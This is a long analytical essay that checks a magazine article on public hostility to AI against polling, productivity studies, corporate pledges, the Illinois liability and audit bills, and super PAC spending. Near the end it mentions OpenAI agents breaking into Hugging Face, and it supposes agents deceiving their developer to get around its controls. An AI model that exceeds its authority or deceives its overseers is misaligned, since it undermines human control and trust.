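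Campaigners began testing the Hugging Face break-in as a message almost immediately. In July and August, the research firm Engagious showed messages about AI risk to focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who used dials to record their reactions. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the most effective story in favor of safety rules started with current problems such as jobs and data centers, moved on to the break-in, and only then turned to future catastrophes. This fits the evidence that extinction is a weak message by itself. But focus groups are small, and the method can't show how much the break-in added to the story's effect.

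The second event was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. On September 8, he announced on X that he was leaving and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported 142 million views within about a day and a half, and Fortune (2026) reported more than 150 million by September 10. X can count the same person more than once, and many viewers were probably outside the United States, but the post was far more prominent than most warnings about AI.

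Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that the message was not new. But Coxon was harder to dismiss as a salesman than Amodei or Altman. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before his shares in Anthropic would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising its value. He also blamed the companies directly. An executive's warning may make people fear the technology, but an employee who resigns and calls the companies reckless also gives them a reason to be angry at the companies.

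Anthropic's own staff then strengthened the accusation. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport was more shocked by the responses than by the resignation. In the title, Newport treats Hubinger's honesty as a threat, an example of how a sincere warning can create hostility toward the people who give it.

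Axios wrote that until Coxon's post, much of the backlash had been about tangible problems such as lost jobs, deepfakes and power bills. If so, talk of extinction was at most a minor cause of the hostility Barnes described in April.

It is still uncertain whether either event changed public opinion. In Rutgers University's surveys, the share of Americans who said they were angry about AI rose from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent in August 2026, but most of that rise could have happened before the July break-in. The early-summer poll that Jain described and the October Ipsos poll seem to show a growing fear of extinction, but the pollsters asked different questions of different groups. A rise in the next round of either survey would be better evidence, although it would not show how much of the change was due to Coxon's post and how much to the break-in two months earlier.

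## Has AI delivered benefits that people can see?

AI has produced measurable benefits, but most of them are hard for the public to see. It speeds up some office work, and in a large Swedish trial it helped radiologists find more breast cancers. But around the end of 2025, about nine in ten executives said it had not changed their company's productivity. Barnes writes in The New Republic that the answers on AI's benefits remain "extremely tenuous". That is fair for companies as a whole but too harsh for particular tasks. The three sources Barnes uses vary widely in quality.

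### What executives reported

The February 2026 paper is almost certainly *Firm Data on AI*, by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026). They surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They asked how AI had affected "the volume of sales per employee" at each executive's company over the past three years. The five possible answers ranged from an increase of more than 5 percent to a decrease of more than 5 percent, with "no impact" in the middle.

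Barnes writes that 80 percent of companies actively using AI reported no effect on productivity. The number probably comes from the paper's original abstract, in which Yotzov and colleagues wrote that over 80 percent of firms reported no effect on either employment or productivity. That share is of all the firms surveyed, only 69 percent of which used AI. In a version revised in March, the month before the article, the share reporting no productivity effect was 89 percent.

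Barnes's mistake makes little difference. If every company that didn't use AI answered "no impact", then the 11 percent that reported an effect were all among the 69 percent that used it, and about 84 percent of AI users would have seen no effect. In the United States, where 78 percent of firms used AI and 91 percent of all firms saw no effect, the same calculation shows no effect for 88 percent of users.

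The survey is good. Central banks ran three of the four panels. The British and American panels recruit executives by telephone and confirm who they are, and the panels' past answers about sales and jobs have closely tracked national statistics. Still, an executive has to guess what sales would have been without AI. Sales per employee can also miss real improvements. If a company's accountants finish their reports a day early, but the company sells the same amount with the same staff, the figure doesn't change.

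Most companies had also used AI only lightly or for a short time. Among British firms, the share using it rose from 61 to 71 percent in less than a year. The executives used AI for an average of an hour and a half a week. The share of firms using AI is also uncertain, since a US Census Bureau survey put it at only 18 percent in December 2025. Yotzov and colleagues gave more weight to large employers in three of the four countries, and large firms are more likely to use AI. This may explain part of the gap between the two surveys.

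Barnes leaves out what the same executives expected to happen next:

| | Executives, past three years | Executives, next three years | US employees, next three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms with no productivity effect | 89% | 60% | Not given |
| Average effect on productivity | +0.29% | +1.4% | +0.9% |
| Firms with no employment effect | More than 90% | 63% | Not given |
| Average effect on employment | About zero | −0.7% | +0.5% |

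American executives expected AI to raise productivity by 2.3 percent, more than the others expected, and to reduce their workforce by 1.2 percent. They had seen little effect so far, so their forecasts may be too high or too low.

About 3,000 American workers answered the same questions, and on average they expected AI to add jobs at their own employer. That fits Quinnipiac's polling, where people were much gloomier about the country's job market than about their own jobs.

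### The 95 percent figure

The second source, MIT NANDA's *The GenAI Divide* (2025), is much weaker. NANDA, a project that came out of the MIT Media Lab, develops infrastructure for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. The report draws on interviews with 52 organizations, a survey and a review of 300 publicly known AI projects. The survey had 153 responses, according to Wiblin (2026) in a podcast episode criticizing the report.

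The report is inconsistent about what the 95 percent refers to. It first says that 95 percent of organizations get zero return from generative AI, and soon afterward that 5 percent of AI pilots are extracting millions in value, which is the version closest to Barnes's. In its detailed figures, the 5 percent are organizations that had put a custom or vendor-sold AI system into production, compared with 60 percent that had evaluated such systems and 20 percent that had reached the pilot stage.

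Wiblin points out that, on those figures, 80 percent of organizations never ran a pilot and a quarter of those that did were successful, which is five times the success rate Barnes reports. However, Raynovich (2025), an industry analyst, notes in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* that the report never explains how the samples behind these percentages relate to one another, so the 25 percent is doubtful too. Raynovich also quotes Kevin Werbach, a Wharton professor, who read the report several times and could not find where the 95 percent came from.

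The claim of "zero return" depends on how the researchers defined success. They counted a system as successful if users or executives said it had caused a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. Werbach observes that a project can miss that standard and still bring some return. The researchers required a large benefit but little proof of it, since an interviewee's word was enough.

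The period was also short. Penn (2025), in *Why 95% of People Calling the MIT AI Study a Failure*, quotes the report's warning that six months may be too little time to judge complex systems. The report's researchers also found that large companies took nine months or longer to get from a pilot to full use, so many of their pilots could have missed the cutoff because they were still under way.

The sample is also small. Five percent of 52 organizations is two or three. Even if the researchers had picked all 52 at random, three successes would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 16 percent.

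The figure also excludes the most common use of AI at work. Nearly 40 percent of organizations had deployed general tools such as ChatGPT, and workers at more than 90 percent of the companies regularly used personal AI tools for their jobs. The researchers played this down because such tools mostly help individuals and don't show up in profits. They also described companies that saved $2 million to $10 million a year by ending outsourcing contracts for customer service and document processing.

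Wiblin adds that all four of the report's writers were developing or selling AI agent technology, which the report recommends as the solution. This gave the writers a reason to describe existing AI as a failure, though it doesn't make their findings false. According to Fortune (2025), stock traders nevertheless treated the report as an indictment of AI as a whole.

Ten weeks after the MIT report, Wharton published one that seemed to contradict it. *Why You Can't Trust Most AI Studies* (Romero, 2025) contrasts MIT's August finding that 95 percent of pilots were failing with Wharton's October finding that 75 percent of enterprises were seeing a positive return. Both could be partly right, because a company can get a positive return from chatbots while its custom system fails. Neither figure is a good guide to whether the public gains more from AI than it loses.

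### Productivity figures made to please the boss

Barnes's third source is *The AI Great Leap Forward* (Lee, 2026), a post on Han-Chung Lee's personal blog. It compares corporate AI programs to Mao's 1958 campaign, when Chinese officials competed to report impossible grain harvests. The government believed the reports and took more grain, and farmers starved.

Lee describes a similar competition inside companies. One team reports that AI cut its development time by 40 percent, so the next team reports 60 percent. A third says it has automated 80 percent of its analysts' work, though just as many people still do that work. Nobody asks how the teams measured these gains. The board is delighted with the numbers and spends more on AI.

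Companies then make the problem worse by setting targets for AI use. Some rank employees by how many prompts they write or how much of their code comes from AI. An employee who has to write 50 prompts a week can meet that target with pointless ones. Lee cites Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once people try to hit it.

The post is persuasive about incentives, and it matches complaints about pressure at work that readers of Barnes's article posted on Hacker News. But it is a satirical essay with no data on how many companies behave this way. Unreliable figures also don't prove that there was no gain, since a team that claims 40 percent may have achieved 10 percent.

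Lee's account is also hard to reconcile with the survey of executives. If inflated reports were fooling executives at most companies, those executives should have told the central banks that AI had raised productivity a lot, but nine in ten reported no effect. Either such reports are less common than Lee suggests, or executives don't believe them.

A company could find out whether an AI tool helps by giving it to a random half of a team and comparing the results. Davenport says in *Ten Reasons Why We Won't See Productivity Improvements from GenAI* that organizations don't do this.

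### Faster tasks and slower economies

Academic researchers have run such comparisons and often found clear gains. The Decoder describes a study of customer service in which workers with an AI assistant resolved 14 to 15 percent more issues an hour, and less experienced workers gained the most. In an early study of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, developers who used it worked 55.8 percent faster. These findings, which don't depend on anyone's internal targets, are the best answer to Barnes's complaint that nobody can say how AI would improve the workplace.

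Gains on single tasks shrink when spread over a whole job. The American employees whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI for an average of 1.8 hours a week. If it made them 15 percent faster during those hours, they would save about 16 minutes, or 0.7 percent of a 40-hour week. Even if it doubled their speed, the gain would be only 4.5 percent. The company gains nothing if employees spend the saved time waiting for someone else's approval.

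The benefits are also uneven. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 corporate executives and found substantial differences. Fortune (2026) cites a study by the accounting firm PwC in which 20 percent of companies captured nearly three-quarters of AI's economic value. A survey can therefore find that most firms see no effect while a few gain a lot.

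National productivity figures were healthy in late 2026. American output per hour rose 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. In that quarter alone, productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), but the rate in manufacturing was only 0.3 percent. One would expect a technology used mainly in offices to produce faster growth outside factories, but quarterly figures vary a lot, and the release did not break down the causes.

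AI is unlikely to explain much of the total. A rise of 2.1 percent is close to the average since the late 1940s. Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) notes that productivity has grown consistently since the pandemic, so the growth began before ChatGPT came out. An effect as small as the American executives' estimate for AI, less than 0.3 percent over three years, would not be visible in these statistics.

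Economists disagree about how much AI will raise productivity. Yotzov and colleagues contrast an estimate by Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel Prize-winning economist, that AI will raise US productivity by at most 0.66 percent in total over ten years, with a 2023 Goldman Sachs forecast of 1.5 percentage points every year for ten years. The two use different measures of productivity, but that accounts for little of the gap. An effect as large as Goldman's forecast should eventually be obvious, but statisticians may never be able to separate one as small as Acemoglu's from other influences on productivity.

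### A benefit to patients

Some of the strongest evidence of a public benefit comes from breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., The Lancet, January 2026) reports the full results of a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. The researchers randomly assigned each woman's scan either to radiologists supported by AI or to the usual reading by two radiologists without it.

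The radiologists with AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for those without it, and did not raise more false alarms. At those rates, about 67 more of every 1,000 women with cancer would learn of it at screening instead of later. Interim results had also shown that radiologists with AI had 44 percent fewer scans to read, according to ecancer, a news site for cancer specialists.

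The trial's results don't show whether earlier detection helps patients live longer, which is what ultimately matters to them. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 percent less common in the AI group, which is encouraging, but the difference was not statistically significant. The saving in labor may also be smaller in the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram.

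The trial was published three months before Barnes's article, which doesn't mention it. It showed a tangible benefit of the kind Barnes asks for. However, the software reads X-rays and has little in common with the chatbots that OpenAI and Anthropic sell. Someone could welcome this software and still doubt that the public needs a huge expansion of data centers.

### Layoffs and missing jobs

The American labor market was weak in late 2026, but AI had not caused mass unemployment. The unemployment rate was 4.0 percent in November, as HRD America reported in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). That is low by historical standards, but hiring had stalled. A low rate can also hide a shortage of good jobs, because a graduate who wanted to be an analyst but works in a café counts as employed.

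Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while employers normally lay off or fire well over a million people a month. The count relies on companies' own explanations, and some may blame AI because it sounds better to investors than falling sales, while others may not mention AI to avoid bad publicity.

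Goldman also estimates that construction jobs tied to data centers are 319,000 above trend. Most of these jobs go to people other than those losing work in marketing or customer service, and many will end when the buildings are finished.

Layoff counts leave out people who were never hired. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, tried to include them in a November 2026 report with RAISE US. According to Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), the report found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to people who were never hired and names AI as a possible cause.

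The 1.5 million is the gap between the actual number of jobs and a projection, so it depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued. Many companies hired heavily in 2021 and 2022 and then faced higher interest rates, and both would have slowed hiring even without AI. The timing also suggests that AI is only part of the cause. The decline began five months after ChatGPT came out, and as late as February 2024 the Census Bureau found only 5 percent of businesses using AI.

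American executives told Yotzov and colleagues in November 2025 that AI had reduced their workforces by an average of 0.09 percent over three years. Across the whole private sector, that would be somewhat more than 100,000 jobs, less than a tenth of the Burning Glass figure. The executives' estimate does not cover 2026.

### New graduates

Young workers are the group most likely to have lost out already. Yotzov and colleagues cite *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), in which Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied records from ADP, a large payroll company. Among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative employment fell by 16 percent. The economists adjusted for events that affected a whole company, so the fall isn't simply due to a bad year at firms that employ many young programmers.

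The 16 percent is a fall relative to employment in less exposed occupations, so it doesn't mean that AI put one in six of these workers out of a job. If employment in the less exposed occupations grew from 100 to 110, for example, and employment in the exposed ones fell from 100 to about 92, the relative fall would be 16 percent.

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, seems to contradict this, finding that chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or employment in Denmark as of 2024. But an average could hide a loss limited to the youngest workers in a few occupations, and Danish employers may have responded differently or later than American ones. The American result is a reason to take graduates' complaints seriously, though it can't show how much of the general decline in graduate hiring is due to AI.

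If AI reduces employment further, newcomers will probably bear most of the loss. Yotzov and colleagues asked some of the British firms that expected to shrink their workforce how they would do it, and the firms expected about two-thirds of the reduction to come from hiring fewer people. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026) repeats this result without mentioning that it comes only from British firms. In the MIT report, more than 80 percent of the executives in technology and media expected to hire fewer people within two years, though they were a small group from the two industries AI had changed most.

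A company can freeze hiring quietly and truthfully say that it has laid off nobody because of AI, but young people notice when their applications go unanswered. This may help explain why opinion has soured so much among adults under 30 while unemployment has stayed low.

### Why gains may not change people's minds

Barnes assumes that people might accept higher electricity bills and other costs if the benefits of AI were clear. But many of the benefits don't go to the people who bear those costs. An executive at ServiceNow, which sells AI software to businesses, told Fortune that about 90 percent of companies' uses of AI focus on internal productivity and costs. If an insurer uses AI to cut its office costs, customers gain only if their premiums fall. Similarly, an employee who uses AI to finish early may just get more work.

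Pay doesn't automatically keep up with productivity, either. In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent while the cost of labor per unit of output fell at a rate of 0.7 percent, which implies that hourly compensation rose at a rate of about 2.9 percent, more slowly than output per hour. One quarter proves little, and AI may have had nothing to do with it. But if a gap like that lasted, workers could see little of a productivity boom in their paychecks.

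Medical benefits are hard to notice for a different reason. A woman whose cancer is found at an AI-supported screening can't know whether two radiologists would have missed it without AI. A rejected job applicant can't know whether AI was responsible either. But the applicant has probably heard executives predict that AI would take entry-level jobs, so that explanation comes easily to mind.

Many people in the Annenberg survey were already optimistic about AI in medical research, but not about its effect on the country. Another successful trial would mostly confirm what they already think. A cure for a common disease might have a bigger effect, as Amodei has argued, but nobody can test that yet.

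In the Ipsos poll for ABC and The Washington Post, more people called AI good for them personally than good for society, which is the most direct evidence against Barnes's assumption. At least some of them must see a benefit for themselves and still object to what AI does to everyone else, so a faster chatbot would do little to reassure them.

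## Have the companies done what they promised?

The companies have done more to accept safety regulation than to share AI's profits or give communities a say over data centers. Within weeks of Barnes's article, OpenAI disowned the liability shield in the Illinois bill it had supported, and it backed a stronger bill that became law. OpenAI's idea for a public wealth fund had not moved past early talks by July. Microsoft made detailed promises about power and water, but its plan names no outside body to check whether it keeps them.

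### OpenAI's industrial policy paper

OpenAI published the 13-page paper on April 6, 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) and other reports describe these main proposals:

- A public wealth fund would give every American a share in the growth from AI.
- Unemployment benefits and wage insurance would expand automatically once job losses from AI passed set thresholds, according to Particle News. (Wage insurance makes up part of the difference when someone who loses a job has to take a worse-paid one.)
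- The government would invest in measuring AI's effects on work in real time.
- Employers would try out a four-day, 32-hour week with no loss of pay.
- Taxes would shift from wages toward capital gains, corporate income and perhaps automated labor.

AI companies would supply part of the starting money for the national fund, according to a summary by Corsummit. The fund would make long-term investments in AI companies and other businesses and pay the returns to citizens.

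These were suggestions to the government, so OpenAI won't have broken a promise if Congress ignores them. Its web page *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "early and exploratory". OpenAI offered research grants of up to $100,000 to develop them, and had received more than 400 responses by June 9. A fairer test is whether OpenAI has funded or lobbied for the ideas. An earlier New Republic article, *Sam Altman Is Giving OpenAI a Makeover to Woo Democrats*, doubted that the company's lobbyists would ever campaign for social democratic programs.

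OpenAI has gone furthest on the wealth fund. In July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5 percent of the company. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*, Altman wanted every leading American AI developer to put the same share into a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from the state's oil wealth. OpenAI's 5 percent was worth about $42.6 billion.

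That comes to about $125 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. If the fund kept the shares and paid out 4 percent of their value a year, each person would get about $5 annually. Adding 5 percent of Anthropic, at the $900 billion valuation reported in May, would raise the payment to about $10. The dividend would matter to a household only if the companies became many times more valuable or gave up much more of their stock. Senator Bernie Sanders's June bill would take half the stock of the biggest AI companies through a one-time tax, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026).

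The talks about the 5 percent stake were "very preliminary", according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). A month earlier, Stan's *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (2026) had pointed out that no legal mechanism existed for such a plan. The plan also has a serious drawback, because the government can delay the release of a dangerous model and, as a shareholder, would lose money by doing so. OpenAI raised the idea days after the government had held up one of its models, so critics could reasonably see it as a bid for goodwill as well as an act of generosity.

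OpenAI's clearest support for legislation has been on measurement, the cheapest of the proposals. The Office of Senator Warner's *Workforce Transparency Act* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google among the supporters of a federal bill to collect and publish data on how AI is changing work. Better data would help settle arguments about graduate hiring and missing jobs, but it would not give workers financial help. On safety nets, the big AI labs have offered money instead. Platformer reports that they funded a $500 million effort, announced in June, to test wage insurance and other ways of helping workers cope with AI.

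### Microsoft's promises on power and water

In *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure*, published on January 13, 2026, Microsoft promised to pay its own way so that its data centers would not raise other people's electricity bills. Barnes overstates this as a promise to "subsidize utility rates", which would mean lowering those bills. Microsoft also said it would be unfair to ask the public to help pay for AI's electricity when tech companies are so profitable.

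Its main commitments on electricity are to:

- ask utilities and state regulators to set its rates high enough to cover the cost of serving its data centers, including new infrastructure
- tell utilities early how much power it will need, and contract for it in advance
- pay for any improvements to transmission lines and substations that its expansion requires

On water, it promises to:

- improve the "water-use intensity" of the data centers it owns by 40 percent by 2030
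- return more water than it withdraws, within the same water districts
- publish its water use for each data center region in the country

The 40 percent target applies to intensity, the amount of water a data center needs for a given amount of activity, so total water use can still rise. If Microsoft met the target but tripled its activity, it would use 80 percent more water than before. The promise to replace the water therefore matters more to a dry region.

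The electricity promise has a bigger gap, because a new data center can raise the market price of power for everyone, as has happened in the auctions run by PJM, the Mid-Atlantic grid operator. Even if Microsoft paid the full cost of its own service, its neighbors' bills could still go up, and none of the steps in its plan would compensate them.

The plan also covers only data centers that Microsoft builds, owns and operates, which leaves out any it rents from other companies. Microsoft says it won't ask towns for lower property taxes, but it makes no such promise about state tax breaks like Virginia's, which are worth far more than most towns could offer.

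Barnes's complaint that the plan has no independent accountability mechanism is right about water but too sweeping about power. State commissions, which are independent of Microsoft, approve electricity rates. If a commission sets a rate that makes large data centers cover their costs, the company has to pay it. But commissions regulate utilities, and nobody has asked them to certify that Microsoft is keeping its promises. On water, Microsoft will report its own figures by region rather than by building, and the plan names no auditor.

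Microsoft said it would carry out its commitments in the first half of 2026. On the day of the announcement, Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Vows Its Data Centers Won’t Boost Consumer Power Costs* (2026) noted that it was unclear how the company would do this. The results in the plan come from projects already under way. Microsoft had contracted for 7.9 gigawatts of new generation in the Midwest, was spending more than $25 million on water and sewer improvements near its data center in Leesburg, Virginia, and had helped build a plant in Quincy, Washington, that recycles cooling water. In Wisconsin, it was supporting a special rate that would charge very large customers the cost of their electricity.

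These projects show that the promises are practical, but a company naturally picks its best examples. Microsoft's *Building AI infrastructure the Community-First way in Canada* (2026) extended the approach to Canada in April, but it makes new promises rather than reporting results from the first set. Better evidence would come from the regional water figures and from the positions Microsoft takes when regulators set rates in states where it has not made a deal.

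### The Illinois liability shield

Barnes's most serious example is Senate Bill 3444, because it concerns who pays after a disaster. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), as the bill is titled, would have protected the developers of the most expensive AI models from liability for "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to result either from someone using the model to create or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model acting with no meaningful human intervention and doing something that would be a crime if a person did it.

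To get this protection, a developer had to meet three conditions:

1. It had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.
2. It had published a safety protocol on its website and followed it before releasing the model.
3. It had published a report on the model's risks when it released the model.

The first condition leaves out negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care. Recklessness is worse, because it means ignoring a known, serious risk. Suppose a company tests a model carelessly, misses its ability to help someone make nerve gas, and 150 people die in an attack. Their families could ordinarily sue for negligence, though they might lose, but under SB 3444 they would have had to prove recklessness.

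The bill could also have left a careless company safer from lawsuits after a larger attack than after a smaller one. If the same attack had killed or seriously injured 50 people and done little damage to property, it would not have counted as a critical harm, and the families could have sued for negligence as usual.

The other two conditions were easy to meet. The protocol had to include only a "high-level summary" of the company's tests and safeguards, and the company could redact it to protect trade secrets. The bill set no minimum level of safety and did not require anyone outside the company to check. A developer could skip both documents if it did not foresee a material difference between a new model and one it had already evaluated.

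OpenAI testified for SB 3444. A spokesperson, quoted by Quartz, said the company supported "approaches like this" because they reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* adds that Caitlin Niedermeyer, who works on policy at OpenAI, warned against a patchwork of inconsistent state rules and asked for a single federal framework. The bill would have lapsed if the federal government adopted overlapping rules.

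Anthropic opposed SB 3444 and backed a tougher rival bill, SB 3261. Fortune (2026) reports that SB 3261 would have made developers liable when a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Anthropic therefore objected to weakening liability, not to state regulation.

Experts told Fortune that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass, and it was probably unpopular as well. Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026) quotes Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that was campaigning against the bill, as saying that 90 percent of people in an Illinois poll opposed exempting AI companies from liability. Few people would favor an exemption for any industry if asked so bluntly, but the result is too lopsided for the wording alone to explain.

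### How OpenAI changed sides

Barnes was right in late April that OpenAI supported SB 3444, but the company had changed its position by mid-May. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* quotes Niedermeyer's written testimony to the Illinois Senate: "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to safety, and that some people had mistaken the company's silence about the safe harbor for an endorsement.

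This explanation is hard to accept, because the bill contained little besides the shield. Developers had to publish a safety protocol only if they wanted the protection, so without the shield they would have had no reason to comply. The bill's sponsor had also described it as "an initiative of OpenAI", according to Transformer.

SB 3444 did not get out of committee that spring. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) shows that the Senate extended the committee deadline three times and then, on May 22, sent the bill back to the committee that assigns bills.

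By then, OpenAI had joined Anthropic in supporting SB 315, a new version of SB 3261. OpenAI said that getting legislation right was an iterative process and that it would do all it could to get the bill enacted. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. Dougherty (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that the bill passed the House unanimously, that only five senators voted against it, and that Anthropic sent representatives to the signing.

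The two bills differ most on lawsuits and outside checks. The details of SB 315 come from *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

| | SB 3444 (stalled) | SB 315 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm covered | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion |
| Published safety plan | Optional, in return for the shield | Compulsory for large developers from 2028 |
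| Independent audit | None required | Every year from 2028 |
| Lawsuits by victims | Barred without intent or recklessness | No new right to sue |
| Fines for breaking safety rules | None | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |

### What the audits will check

SB 315 takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audits start a year later. They apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The auditor must know about the safety of advanced models, may not have a financial interest in the company, and may not accept a fee that depends on the result. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it.

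The auditor will check whether the company follows its own safety plan, not whether the plan is good enough. Wisor, who helped shape the law, gave Dougherty the example of a company that promises to do four things, does all four, and still releases a dangerous model. *Show Your Work* (2026), published by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, where Barnes works, also points out that the audits measure companies against their own standards. However, the law requires the plan to address certain subjects, such as cybersecurity and the risks of using a model inside the company, so a developer can't pass with an empty document.

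TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgments without established standards. That is a fair concern. By September, OpenAI was backing four California bills, including one that would respond to it by setting standards for AI auditors and one to create a framework for independent safety assessments, according to Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, OpenAI (2026) also "strongly" supported a bill to protect children who use companion chatbots.

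The law will not cost the companies much. The maximum fine for a first violation is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest developer that must have an audit, and a much smaller share for OpenAI or Anthropic. California law already required large developers to publish similar safety plans. Barnes asked companies to accept regulation "even at financial cost", and support for SB 315 is only a weak test of whether they will.

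### The New Yorker's findings about Altman

Barnes connects OpenAI's conduct to the pattern of convenient reversals by Altman that Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker. They investigated for a year and a half, according to Pixel Envy's *The New Yorker Profiles Sam Altman*. The Trichordist's *@RonanFarrow and @AndrewMarantz* says they drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. The documents include memos in which senior OpenAI figures, including former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, accuse Altman of misleading colleagues and being evasive, particularly about safety and how the company was run.

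In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, the interviewer says that Farrow and Marantz see Altman's brief firing in 2023 as a key to understanding his leadership. They also looked at how he presents OpenAI to regulators and world leaders, which they discuss in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026).

Altman answered the accusations in several on-the-record conversations with the reporters. Pixel Envy's blogger, who found the investigation careful and fair, complains that Altman seemed unable to remember much about the events. That does little to refute memos by people who were there. But some of his accusers, including Sutskever and Dario Amodei, now compete with him. The memos are also mainly about his honesty with colleagues, and they don't show that every later change in OpenAI's policy was cynical.

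Altman appears to have reversed his public position on regulation. In May 2023, he proposed to a Senate subcommittee that a new agency license the most capable AI models. Two years later, he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. He may have had good reasons, but the later position was also much more convenient for a company trying to release models quickly.

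OpenAI's reversal in Illinois fits the pattern, though this time it moved toward stricter rules. It gave up little by abandoning an unpopular bill that experts expected to fail. Still, it is unfair for critics to ask a company to change its conduct and then treat every change as proof of bad faith. A better test is whether OpenAI keeps supporting audits when they become expensive or delay a product, and no one will know that until at least 2028.

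### The companies' best defense

OpenAI and Microsoft could say that Barnes judged them too early. The article came out less than three weeks after OpenAI's paper and just over three months after Microsoft's plan. No company can create a national wealth fund or set its own electricity rates, so both companies depended on governments to act. In Illinois, OpenAI then did what Barnes wanted and supported the audits voluntarily.

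OpenAI could add that preferring one national law to fifty state laws is different from opposing regulation. Companies in many industries want uniform rules, and OpenAI has called on Congress to make national rules for advanced AI mandatory. The argument would be more convincing if its president, Greg Brockman, had not given millions to a super PAC that fights state regulation while no federal law exists. (OpenAI distanced itself from the super PAC in May.)

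Anthropic has a simpler defense because Barnes gives no example of it breaking a promise, despite telling both Amodei and Altman to rebuild public trust. Anthropic also supported the stricter side on the Illinois bills from the start.

### Transparency, regulation and local consent

Barnes demands openness, regulation and a local say over data centers. The companies have moved furthest on regulation, by supporting SB 315.

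That law will also make them somewhat more open by requiring them to publish reports on new models and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. But it defines an incident narrowly, mostly requiring deaths, injuries or enormous damage. OpenAI's agents hurt nobody when they broke into Hugging Face in July, so a similar event would probably count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls and had materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. The public could still hear about such an event late, or only because the company chose to announce it.

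The companies have made the least progress on local consent. Microsoft promises to listen to communities and to place staff in major data center locations to work with local leaders, but it does not promise to abandon a project if residents vote against it. Its plan also calls for faster permits for electricity projects and water-efficient data centers, which could leave residents less time to object. Communities that have stopped data centers have mostly used powers they had before the companies made any promises.

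## Has the hostility changed elections and laws?

Hostility to data centers has changed local laws and led candidates in both parties to promise tougher rules, but it probably did not decide who won the November 2026 midterms. The AI industry's largest super PAC lost the general election race it spent the most on. The federal bills to pause or ban AI have not become law, and New York's RAISE Act, one of the main state laws on AI safety, predates Barnes's article.

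### Leading the Future and its rivals

Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the super PAC Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. Its biggest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, as well as the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. The group supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws.

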